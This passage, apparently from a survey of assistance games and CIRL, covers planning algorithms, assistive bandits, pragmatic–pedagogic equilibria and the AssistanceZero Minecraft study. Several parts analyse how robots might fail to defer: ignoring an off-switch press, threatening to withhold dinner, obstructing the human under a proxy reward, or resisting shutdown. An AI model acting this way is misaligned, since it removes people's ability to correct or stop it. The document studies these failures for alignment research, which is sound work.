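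In the six-goal example, one best solution to the relaxed problem gives B and C a fraction of ½ each for both signals, so every goal counts as fully served. After rounding, the two signals get different replies half the time, and the assistant can serve all six goals. Otherwise they get the same reply, and it can serve only three. The average is 4.5 goals, or 75% of the best. In a similar example with ten signals and ten actions that serve separate goals, the average would be 65%, and it approaches 63% as both numbers grow. A planner can often do better by rounding several times and keeping the best policy.

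A 63% guarantee may still be of little use. In the office supplies example, a robot that ignores the human already earns 51.50, which is 74% of the 69.27 that the optimal pair earns.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the assistant defers to the human. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, and the human never errs. An assistant that obeys "go" and "stop" earns 9 on average, and one that acts regardless earns 8. The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, and rescaling −10 to 0 and +10 to 1 changes these averages to 0.95 and 0.90. The assistant that acts regardless therefore earns about 95% of the best possible reward, so a designer who wants the assistant to defer has to check for that separately.

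### Learning a code over many rounds

The algorithm described so far chooses both players' policies centrally. When each player learns separately over T rounds, the shortfall from 63% is at most about T^¾, but this bound depends on the human being stable and the assistant being adaptive.

The human follows the central algorithm, which by itself has a shortfall of about √T and changes its answer only about √T times. The algorithm usually keeps its previous fractional solution and reuses the same random draws for rounding, so the policy changes only when the fractional solution does.

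The assistant has a separate learner for each human action, and each learner sees only the reward for the reply it chose. Over 10,000 rounds, the human's policy stays the same for about 100 rounds at a time. In each of these 100 periods, the assistant loses about √100 = 10 units of reward while learning the right replies, for a total of about 1,000, which is 10,000^¾. If the human changed policy every few rounds, the assistant would never learn the right replies before the policy changed again.

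A shared code reduces the shortfall from each change of policy. Before play begins, the players agree on a random string of human actions to announce a change, and on further strings to identify each assistant policy. With two possible human actions, three possible replies and 10,000 rounds, the announcement takes 27 actions and identifying one of the nine policies takes four more. The probability that ordinary play produces the announcement is at most 1 in 10,000. The message length grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, which brings the total shortfall down to about √T. No pair of algorithms can improve on √T in general, even if the human has only one action.

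These rates leave out large factors. In the same example, if the unstated constants in the theorems are 1, the bound exceeds the total available reward until T is above 100 million rounds without a code, or about a million with one. Both are worst-case bounds, so actual learning may be much faster.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient learning algorithm can beat the 63% factor, assuming that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

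The repeated game leaves out much of what makes the full CIRL game hard. The assistant's reply in one round has no effect on the next round, so it never has to choose between acting now and keeping its options open. The researchers do not study long interactions under a single fixed preference, and leave them for future work.

The sequence of preferences must also be fixed before play begins. Suppose there are three meals and two signals, and the meal the human wants can depend on what the players have done so far. The players choose their policies independently in each round, so for at least one meal they succeed no more than half the time. If the human wants such a meal in every round, the players succeed in at most half the rounds on average. The best fixed pair of policies in hindsight gets the two most common meals right, and so succeeds in at least two-thirds of the rounds. With five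 meals and four signals, the same argument rules out even the 63% guarantee. People's preferences rarely change in the worst possible way, but they can change in response to what an assistant does.

The largest difference from CIRL is that the assistant sees the reward, so it needs no belief about θ and uses a human action only to look up past results. It would learn to obey "stop" by sometimes ignoring it and recording the loss. In a real system, the reward it sees would probably be a rating or some other measurement, so it would maximise a stand-in for what the person wants.

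A learner can do without this feedback if the human's responses are informative enough. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a learner that never sees rewards. The learner announces its policy at the start of each episode, and the human responds as well as possible. For example, if the learner can unlock doors in a maze, each choice of doors creates a new maze, and the human's route through it rules out some possible targets. The paper's algorithm brings the average loss per episode towards zero, under an assumption about how well the learner can identify suboptimal behaviour. The theory also depends on how the human behaves, which a designer can't prescribe.

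### A human who is still learning

Both models also assume that the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who has to learn it by trial and error. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, called arms, that pay out at unknown average rates. In each round, the human asks for an arm, and the robot decides which arm to pull. The human then sees the payout, while the robot sees only what the human asks for.

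Helping someone who already knows the best arm is easy, even if they make mistakes. The robot can pull whichever arm the human has requested most often. If there are two arms and the human asks for the better one 80% of the time, the robot makes at most five wrong pulls on average, however long the game lasts. For someone learning alone, the number of wrong pulls grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

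The same robot can fail permanently with a human who is learning. Suppose one arm has a known payout, and the other is better but has an unlucky start. A human who always asks for the arm that looks best will go back to the known one. Once the robot starts pulling that arm, nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. A better robot tries every arm occasionally, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise pulls the arm the human has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the fraction of rounds in which this robot makes mistakes goes to zero, provided the human asks most often for the arm with the best average so far.

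A person who learns poorly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. When payouts are only 0 or 1, a person can follow the rule "win-stay, lose-shift", asking for the same arm after a 1 and a different arm after a 0. A person who follows this rule alone never stops choosing bad arms. But the robot can work out the last payout from each request, so it can run the best known bandit strategy as if it had seen the payouts itself.

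Chan and colleagues tested simulated humans on a bandit with four arms and 50 rounds. They trained one robot for each learning strategy and another that assumed the human already knew the best arm. The figures show how much each robot changed the total reward, compared with the human playing alone:

| Human's strategy | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the human knows |
|---|---|---|
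| Usually ask for the arm with the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Ask for each arm with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favour arms that look good or are still uncertain | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal solo strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the correct model, the human who followed win-stay, lose-shift lost only 3.5 compared with always pulling the best arm, while the best unassisted strategy lost 3.2. The small loss in the last row comes from imperfect training, since a robot that just obeyed would have left the result unchanged.

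When the robot mistook a learner for someone with settled preferences, the outcome was worse in four of the five cases than if it had given no help. After five requests from some of the learners, the robot's estimate of the payouts was also worse than when it started, because it had treated their experiments as firm preferences. This is one way a robot can become too confident to defer.

Even with a correct model, a good robot in this game doesn't always do what the human tells it. When Chan and colleagues let the robot choose between pulling an arm and leaving the choice to the human, it learned to first try arms on the human's behalf, then watch what the human chose, and finally pull the best arm itself.

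The human's ignorance also makes planning harder. For a fixed human strategy, the robot faces a POMDP whose hidden state now includes what the human has learned so far as well as θ. Chan and colleagues avoided tracking that state explicitly by training a neural network in simulation. They simulated the human with simple algorithms, and pulling an arm never changed the world for later rounds.

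## Computing the human's best reply inside the planner

A planner for the one-step game can work out the human's best signal for each goal instead of searching through the human's policies. In 2018, Malik and colleagues showed how to do this at every step of a longer game. Their method, a modified Bellman update, removes the human's decision rules from the search, so the number of actions to consider at each step no longer grows with the number of possible goals.

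### The old update and the new one

In the coordinator's POMDP, a conditional plan consists of a decision rule δ for the human, an action aᴿ for the robot, and a later plan for each action the human might take. Value iteration works backwards, so it already has the α-vectors of the later plans. Write W(aᴴ, s′, θ) for the value of the later plan that follows aᴴ, starting from state s′, when the human wants θ. If the reward depends only on the state and θ, the entries of the new plan's α-vector are

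α(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, δ(θ), aᴿ) W(δ(θ), s′, θ), summing over s′.

The planner has to repeat this calculation for every δ. The modified update has no δ, and uses whichever human action a leads to the most reward:

α(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ maxₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a, aᴿ) W(a, s′, θ).

The sum inside the maximum is the human's value for action a, which we can call Q(s, a; θ). The planner can compute it directly because the human knows θ, sees the state and can predict the robot's replies. (A robot with private observations would break this last condition.)

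Suppose the vegetables are chopped and two steps remain. The robot waits while the human takes rice, takes bread or does nothing. It then cooks curry after rice, cooks soup after bread, and waits again if the human did nothing. Counting only dinner, with γ = 0.9, the human's values are:

| | Take rice | Take bread | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wants soup | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Human wants curry | 9 | 0 | 0 |

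The modified update takes the largest number in each row, which gives the α-vector (9, 9). The old method would combine the same robot plan with all nine decision rules, including "rice for both", which gives (0, 9). No rule gives more than 9 in either position, so the planner doesn't need to evaluate the other eight.

### Why the best plan survives

Once the robot's plan is fixed, each entry depends only on what a human with that preference would do, so the entry for curry is unaffected by what a human who wants soup would do. A single decision rule can therefore maximise every entry at once. Its α-vector is at least as good as any other rule's at every belief, so the planner can safely discard the rest. Malik and colleagues conclude that value iteration with the modified update still finds an optimal policy for any CIRL game with a rational human.

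This also deals with the circularity that made whole decision rules necessary, because a conditional plan specifies the robot's reply to each human action without referring to beliefs. The planner tries every possible reply and uses the prior only to choose among the finished plans. The robot's replies in the chosen plan are the ones it would have picked after Bayesian updating.

For a given set of later plans, each step of value iteration now takes less time and memory by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. With three human actions, the factor is 9 for two meals and 729 for six. The savings multiply over several steps because each step also has fewer later plans to combine. With two meals, the number of three-step plans before pruning falls from about 4 × 10¹⁸ to 1,594,323.

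### Replacing the perfectly rational human

The maximum assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Malik and colleagues replace it with an average over what the human might do:

α(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ Σ π(a | Q) Q(s, a; θ), summing over the human's actions.

π can be any rule that turns the human's Q-values into action probabilities. For a Boltzmann-rational human, π is proportional to exp(βQ). The experiments also included simulated people who usually choose the best action but occasionally pick at random, and people with a bias towards waiting. In each case Q includes the robot's later replies, so the human can still choose an action partly for what it teaches the robot.

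The optimality proof doesn't carry over to these humans, because it assumes the human takes the highest-value action. Suppose the robot already knows that the human wants curry, which is worth 10. Rice adds 3 and bread adds 1, as before. If the robot will cook curry whatever the human takes, a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 takes rice 88% of the time, and the average reward is 12.76 before discounting. If the robot will cook nothing after bread, taking bread is worth 1 instead of 11, so the human almost never takes it and the average rises to 13.00.

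So the plan with the higher reward includes a threat to withhold dinner over a small mistake. Standard pruning discards "cook nothing" because some other last action is better at every belief, so the planner never finds this plan. Few people would want such a plan, but the example shows that the modified update with standard pruning doesn't always maximise the modelled reward when the human makes errors.

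An earlier solution method rules out such threats. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, model a Boltzmann-rational human who sees the robot's action before choosing their own. Each step of the game has to satisfy four conditions:

1. The human chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q depends on θ and on the robot's current belief.
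2. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using those probabilities.
3. The robot's next action maximises expected value under its new belief.
4. Q equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, including the robot's response to its new belief.

The fourth condition leads back to the first, so the planner has to find choice probabilities and belief updates that are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues call such a solution a pragmatic–pedagogic equilibrium. They adapted the idea from research on human teaching, in which a teacher chooses examples to help a learner form the right belief, and the learner knows they are being taught. In the CIRL version, the human's goal is to get dinner made, so they teach the robot only as far as that helps.

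Fisac and colleagues solved these conditions backwards in time, using a finite grid of beliefs. The 2018 method doesn't need a grid or a separate search for a fixed point, because each plan already specifies the robot's replies.

### The cooking experiments

In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, each player can prepare one unit of an ingredient per step, and the pair earns 1 for making the recipe the human wants. With two ingredients, exact planning took:

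| Recipes | Standard value iteration | With the modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

The modified planner is about 60 times faster than the standard one with two recipes and 3,500 times faster with three. When a third ingredient was added, it took five seconds to solve a problem that the standard planner could not solve in two hours.

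For larger games, the researchers applied the same idea to approximate planners such as POMCP, which builds a tree of possible histories and estimates values by simulating play. The adapted version also keeps a running estimate of each human action's value for each θ, and the simulated human uses these estimates to choose actions. The planner's value estimate converges to the optimal value as the number of simulations grows.

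With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the adapted planner earned an average of 0.63. Ordinary POMCP earned 0.43, and FV-POMCP, a version designed for teams, earned 0.51. Results varied widely between runs, with a reported margin of about 0.2 for the adapted planner. Its advantage was clearer in games with two recipes and six or seven ingredients, where only the adapted planner solved them in 30,000 simulations.

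Point-based value iteration, which plans for a limited set of beliefs, showed a similar pattern. Given an hour of computation, both versions earned 0.9025, the maximum after discounting, with three or four ingredients. The standard version earned nothing with five, while the adapted version still earned the maximum with five, six and seven. In a test with four recipes, the standard version earned 0.45 and the adapted version 0.68, roughly what a pair would earn by making two and three of the recipes correctly, respectively.

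Malik and colleagues also tried a Mars rover game, in which the human and rover take turns steering and only the human knows what each type of rock is worth. On a five-by-five grid with four rocks, both standard planners ran out of memory once the rover could take more than one step per turn. The adapted planner solved the game with two steps each in under two hours. These were substantial gains for 2018, although the grid is tiny compared with the terrain a real rover covers.

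### What the human's teaching adds

Solving larger games let the researchers compare an optimal human-robot pair with a pair in which the human acts like an expert working alone and the robot expects this. With three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right meal, while the other pair failed up to half the time.

A human who acts as if alone can mislead the robot, as one example from the paper shows. A sandwich needs one unit of meat and two of bread, while soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot begins with meat. A lone expert who wants soup is equally likely to start with any of the three ingredients, and one who wants a sandwich is equally likely to start with meat or bread. Two-thirds of the time, then, the first ingredient prepared by someone who wants soup also suits a sandwich. If the robot starts at 0.5 for each meal and sees the human prepare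 bread, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.6 for the sandwich, so the robot's best guess is wrong if the human wants soup.

In the optimal pair of policies, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but the robot knows that a human who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes, so it infers that one who waits wants a sandwich. Waiting needn't delay the meal, because a sandwich takes only three units and the human and robot can prepare four in two rounds.

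Fisac and colleagues give an example in which the human's actions stay the same and only the robot's interpretation changes. The robot starts out believing that the human wants salad, but the human wants soup. The human waits when they could have added spinach, which only the salad needs. A robot that expects the human to act like an expert working alone doesn't pick up on this and gets the meal wrong. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and revises its belief.

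They then compared the two approaches on four recipes, with humans of varying reliability:

| Simulated human | Lone-expert approach | Pragmatic–pedagogic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% correct | 29% correct |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

So a teacher who makes some mistakes (β = 5) can be easier to help than a flawless expert who ignores the robot. At β = 1 the human's choices are so noisy that teaching barely helps.

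In these comparisons, the robot's model of the human was correct. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, most with technical backgrounds. Each person cooked with one robot that expected the person to teach it and another that expected the person to act like an expert working alone. Across all the tasks, the first robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, but no better with two, three or four.

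Ten of the 12 participants preferred the robot that expected teaching. The researchers had told them which robot was the "student" and which the "observer", so these labels may have influenced the ratings. Many said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she chose ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If people teach regardless of what the robot expects, much of the benefit may come from their behaviour rather than the robot's planning.

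### More than one good code

If humans who want soup always begin with tomatoes, a human who wants a sandwich can begin with bread instead of pausing. Bread identifies the sandwich just as well, and the pair can still finish in two rounds.

Fisac and colleagues warn that their equilibrium may not be unique either. In their example, a human presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, and both the matching code and its reverse are equilibria, like the two codes for office supplies. If there is no penalty for pressing the buttons, random pressing that the robot ignores also satisfies the four conditions. Exact planning with the modified update would rule out the random solution because another plan yields more reward, but it wouldn't determine which of the two useful codes to use, since both yield the same reward.

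In a recent example, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of language models on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off as a signal. The other player earns the pair 10 points by naming the right animal and loses them 10 by naming the wrong one. The first player can also give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees the pair a total of 5.

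In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 read it as a dog, and each described its own choice as the usual or natural one. Paying to reveal the animal would have been better, since neither model had reason to expect the other to share its code. Newer models don't reliably avoid this mistake. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

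Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on whichever code seems most obvious, and suggest that robots take this into account. Alternatively, the robot can choose a code and teach it. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, studied people using a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of several objects. A notepad and a marker may lie so close together that pushing straight towards one could mean either. The robot might instead interpret "up" as the notepad and "down" as the marker, but a new user has no way of knowing this.

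The robot guesses which object the person wants and exaggerates the arm's movement in the direction that would have made the request clearest. A limit on how much reward the robot may give up by exaggerating keeps the movement helpful for the task. In a user study, this reduced the time people spent controlling the robot and worked better than written instructions or leaving people to figure out for themselves how to make requests. The robot needs a rough idea of what the person wants before it can demonstrate how to ask for it.

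### What stays expensive

Removing the decision rules leaves only the robot's own plans. Their number grows as before but starts smaller. For three actions per player, the worst-case formula in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012) gives 3 plans for the last step, 3 × 3³ = 81 two-step plans, 3 × 81³ = 1,594,323 three-step plans, and about 10¹⁹ four-step plans.

The formula also explains why extra ingredients slowed the planner more than extra recipes did. A recipe adds entries to each α-vector but no new plans, while an ingredient adds plans because it gives the robot another action and adds another branch for the human's response. With four actions per player, there are about 4.4 trillion three-step plans before pruning.

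When there are few possible goals, keeping the decision rules can take less computation than the modified update. With two meals, a forward search from a known prior considers 81 combinations per step, or 531,441 over three steps, which is about a third of the 1,594,323 unpruned plans under the modified update. With six meals, the forward search considers about 2.8 × 10¹¹ combinations over three steps, while the number of plans stays the same. The modified update therefore helps most when there are many possible goals, the human has few actions and the game is short.

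The forward search can plan separately for each human action because it fixes the decision rule first. Under the modified update, the human's choice depends on all the robot's replies, so the planner has to choose those replies together. At a single belief, this joint choice is the one-step game with later plans in place of the assistant's actions. The NP-hardness result of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore applies even to this part of the calculation.

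Point-based methods limit the growth by keeping only the best plan for each belief in a chosen set. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011) used this approach in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* on problems with around a thousand states, whereas exact planning seemed infeasible beyond a few dozen. They distinguish two sources of computational difficulty, the number of possible histories and the number of dimensions in a belief. Their method mainly addresses the number of histories, but a large Θ increases the number of dimensions.

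### The effect on the robot's incentives

When the human is rational and planning is exact, the modified update changes the computation but not the game. The robot still follows an optimal policy of the full game, so all four incentives remain.

The off-switch game shows how this calculation can lead a robot to defer to the human. The robot's action is worth either +10 or −10. Acting without asking has the α-vector (10, −10), and switching off has (0, 0). If the robot asks and obeys, the human's best reply is "go ahead" when the action is worth +10 and "switch off" when it is worth −10, which gives (10, 0). If the robot believes the action is good with probability 0.9, the expected value is 8 for acting, 0 for switching off and 9 for asking, so it asks.

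If the human errs with probability e, asking is still worth 10(p − e), so the robot's rule for when to defer doesn't change. The robot also still has reason to seek information and to read the human's actions as signals, as long as the human's choices depend on θ.

Approximate planning is less safe. In the adapted POMCP, the simulated human sometimes tries answers that look worse, to estimate their value. If the search stops early, these answers can make the human look less reliable than they are. Suppose the real human never errs but 15% of the simulated answers are wrong. At p = 0.9, asking then appears to have an expected value of 7.5, compared with 8 for acting without asking, so the robot acts, even though the true expected value of asking is 9. Malik and colleagues scored their planners by the reward earned from meals and rocks, which does not show how often a shortened search would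 make a robot stop deferring.

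## Fixing a model of the human and training the robot against it

Even with the modified update, the planner has to work out how the human would respond to every plan the robot might follow. A designer can avoid this by choosing a single policy for the human in advance, or learning one from data, and then computing the robot's best response to it. Researchers have used this approach to train an assistant for a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. However, the robot can interpret people and defer to them only as well as the model describes them.

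### The assistance POMDP

Let the human's policy be a known function π(aᴴ | s, θ), which gives the probability of each human action in state s when the human wants θ. The human then becomes part of the robot's environment, and the game turns into a decision problem for one agent, called an assistance POMDP. Its parts come straight from the game:

- θ is the hidden part of the state, and s is the visible part.
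- The human's actions are observations, because their probabilities depend on θ.
- Each step has two sources of chance. The human's action comes from π, and the next state comes from T.
- The reward for a robot action is the average of R over what the human might want and do.

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule as before, using π(aᴴ | s, θ) as the probability of the human's action. The kitchen robot did the same with its fixed rates for rice and bread. The next state adds no further evidence about θ, because the transition probabilities don't depend on θ.

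When the human's policy is fixed, rice is equally strong evidence for curry whatever the robot plans to do next, so the planner can choose a reply to rice without considering the reply to bread. With three actions per player, a forward search checks 3 × 3 = 9 combinations at each step, or 729 over three steps, compared with 531,441 for two meals when the search included decision rules. The 729 doesn't increase with the number of meals, although each combination takes more arithmetic as Θ grows.

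The robot still has to plan under uncertainty, allowing for everything it might learn along the way, so the same search over ten steps would consider about 3.5 billion combinations. The PSPACE-completeness result for assistants with a fixed human policy applies here. Gori and colleagues, writing about interface design, describe a trade-off in which software for solving one-agent problems is widely available, but a one-agent model can't represent a user who changes strategy in response to the assistant.

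### Hidden-goal MDPs and offers of help

This reduction is older than CIRL. In 2007, Fern and colleagues described an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the goal of the person being helped. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), Fern and Tadepalli named these problems hidden-goal MDPs. The person's policy is part of the problem's definition and, according to the longer 2014 paper, "need not be optimal in any sense". An assistant can therefore help someone with odd or inefficient habits, as long as it has a good model of them.

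Fern and colleagues studied the restricted version called the *helper action MDP*. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant makes an offer, such as opening a door or suggesting a shortcut to a folder. If the offer matches something the person would have been happy to do next, the person accepts it and saves some effort, which earns a reward of 1. Otherwise the person ignores it and loses nothing.

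The simple rule keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done. For each possible offer, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which the person would accept, then makes the offer with the largest total.

Each refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the goals that the offer suited had at least half of that probability, the refusal rules them all out. If they had less than half, then the goals that suit what the person did instead also had less than half, because the assistant had picked the offer with the largest total. Only the goals that suit the person's choice remain, so less than half of the probability is left.

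With 1,000 equally likely folders, the person can therefore refuse at most nine offers before the assistant knows enough to make only acceptable ones. An assistant that knew the goal from the start would have every offer accepted, so the rule's value is at most 9 below the oracle value. More generally, the average number of refusals is at most the entropy of the prior, which measures how unpredictable the goal is. Finding the exact optimum is PSPACE-complete even in this restricted problem.

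The rule works even though the assistant doesn't plan to gather information, because the person reveals the goal by carrying on with the task. Its guarantee also depends on bad offers being harmless. A robot that starts cooking the wrong meal uses up the ingredients, so it may do better to wait or ask. In a helper action MDP, the assistant defers because the rules of the problem let the person ignore any offer without penalty. It would defer even if it were certain of the wrong goal, but only as long as it cannot act without the person's consent.

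### The off switch in the human model

In the general assistance POMDP, the robot can act without the human's consent, so it defers only if its model of the human gives it a reason to. A robot that models the human's use of the off switch as random noise has no reason to leave the switch alone, and fitting the model to data can accidentally produce something close to this assumption.

Suppose a designer trains the human model on recordings of people doing ordinary tasks in which almost nobody stops the robot. People would actually press the switch for 95% of harmful actions and 5% of good ones. The recordings contain too few examples for the model to learn these rates, so it estimates them at 2% and 1%.

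If the robot is 90% sure that an action is good, a press should lower its confidence to 32%. Under the fitted model, its confidence falls only to 82%, so the robot concludes that the press was probably a mistake. The model also underestimates the value of asking. In the ±10 example, it gives 7.93 instead of 8.5, and because acting is worth 8, the robot acts without asking. The model could still predict the recorded behaviour almost perfectly, because the recordings contain so few presses.

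The state also has to include whatever the human is judging. In the off-switch game, the human decides whether to press the switch based on the action the robot has announced. If the state includes only the current condition of the kitchen, a policy of the form π(aᴴ | s, θ) gives the same probability of a press whether the robot is about to serve dinner or throw it away. A press would still be evidence about θ, but it wouldn't be a response to the robot's plan.

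### Building houses in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in a simulation of the video game Minecraft. Only the human sees a plan of the finished house. Both players can move around an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, place blocks and break them. Each position holds one of ten block types, including air. A correct placement or removal earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, whichever player makes it. The assistant never sees the test houses during training.

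The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward. PPO easily learned to build a house it could see. As an assistant, it had to learn to guess the house and build it at the same time, from a very noisy signal. Much of the reward came from the human's actions, and even a sensible guess about where to put a block was often wrong. The assistant learned early that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so it learned to do almost nothing.

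Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, and adding a training signal for choosing the right block type, helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward no longer matches the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building and placing the blocks itself. The best PPO result came from an assistant that lacked one of the four incentives, the incentive to serve the true reward rather than a measured proxy.

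AssistanceZero, the algorithm that gives the paper its name, separates guessing from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network reads the history of the session and has four outputs, known as heads:

- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates the reward still to come.
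- The goal head gives the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house.
- The human head predicts what the human will do next.

AlphaZero needs only the first two because a chess program is given the rules and the full state of the board. An assistant also needs the other two to simulate what might happen. Starting from the current history, the search picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried. It draws a human action from the human head, works out the new state, and uses the goal head to calculate the expected reward. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not visited, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. The result updates the estimated value of every action along the path. After 100 simulations, the assistant favours the actions the search chose most often.

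Training then adjusts the policy head towards the actions the search chose and the value head towards the reward the pair earned. The goal head learns from the true house, which is available in simulation. Its training penalises low probabilities for the correct blocks, so the best predictions are the ones Bayes' rule would give. The network can thus approximate a belief over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses without listing them.

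It has to store only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities. These are enough to calculate the expected reward for placing a block, because the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each block. They can't represent a link between blocks, such as "the walls are all stone or all wood", so the network has to capture it by changing its predictions when the human places the first piece of stone. The network therefore needs memory, and a version without memory built none of the house.

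The goal head also tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18%, although the margins of error overlap.

They tested each assistant on 1,000 games with a simulated human who imitated recorded players:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
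|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

With AssistanceZero's help, the human did about a fifth less work and more of the house got built. AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off search during the test and let the policy head choose actions. Most of the computation is therefore needed only once, during training.

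This training takes considerable computation. It ran for 500 rounds, each of which collected 64 steps from 256 games, or about 8.2 million steps in total. With 100 simulations per step, the search simulated the assistant's choices roughly 800 million times. The paper does not report total computing time. The steps amount to about 5,500 full-length games, a scale that is practical only with a simulated human. The recordings of real people cover only 18 games by five players.

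### Which human to simulate

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds. Two models learned to build by maximising reward, one with random errors that approximate Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Three imitated recorded players, and three combined imitation with a search for actions that earn more reward. The table gives results for both reward maximisers and for the imitation and combined models that used all the recordings. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to what real people did when building alone.

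| Human model | Prediction error | House completed in 10 minutes, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser with random errors | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser using search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximisers built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, apparently because its small errors accumulated. Adding search to the imitation model brought its speed close to that of people and made its predictions only slightly worse.

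The researchers then trained an assistant against each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the imitation-and-search models generally did best, and those trained with the reward maximisers did worst. Boltzmann-rational models are common in work on CIRL because they are easy to analyse, but assistants trained with them did poorly here.

For the study with people, the researchers used an assistant trained against the last model in the table. They compared it with an assistant built roughly the way companies build language models. The comparison assistant first learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, and then to imitate an expert human assistant. It reduced the number of actions a simulated human took only from 245 to 241, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 179.

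Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with an expert human assistant, in varying order. They placed or broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-based assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

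Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, it had built the walls too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. This is good evidence that the assistant infers the goal from human actions.

The study did not test shutdown or deference in the sense of the off-switch game. The human had no off switch, and the assistant could only wait, move, place blocks and break them, so it could not ask for permission. An assistant that accepts a correction to a wall might still resist being turned off, because the correction helps it earn more reward, while a shutdown stops it from earning any.

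### A human who ignores what the robot knows

*AssistanceZero* defines the human's policy as a function of the state and θ alone. It cites the 2016 CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form, but the result in that paper is weaker because it also lets the human's policy depend on the robot's belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also include the robot's belief in their expression for the human's optimal policy.

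A small example shows why the belief matters. The human wants soup or curry with equal probability and has two steps before the robot cooks. During the first step, the human is busy with a phone call in half of all games and points at a recipe, without any penalty, in the other half. In the second step, the human can either point or chop vegetables. Chopping is worth 2, and the right dinner is worth 10. The call is over by the second step, so the kitchen looks the same in both cases.

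If there was no call, the robot already knows the meal, so the human should chop and the pair earns 12. If there was a call, a human who wants curry should point, and one who wants soup can chop. The robot can then take chopping to mean soup, and the pair earns 11 on average. The pair therefore averages 11.5 over all games when the human keeps track of what the robot knows.

A human whose actions depend only on the state, the step and θ must behave the same way in both cases. The best such policy is to point for curry and chop for soup every time, which earns 11. This human can't stop teaching once the robot has understood, or repeat a lesson only when the robot has missed it.

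Even if the human's policy takes the robot's belief into account, fixing that policy also prevents the human from developing new signals to suit a more attentive robot, so training can't discover a better code for the pair. If the policy is based on recordings of people who were not teaching, the trained robot will not interpret anyone's actions as teaching.

The human models in the Minecraft study were better than the formal definition suggests. The imitation network used information from earlier in the session, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that this made it better at predicting people. In half of the recordings, the players worked with a human assistant who couldn't see the plan, so the network may have learned some teaching behavior from those sessions. The search didn't add any teaching behavior, because it planned as though the assistant would do nothing.

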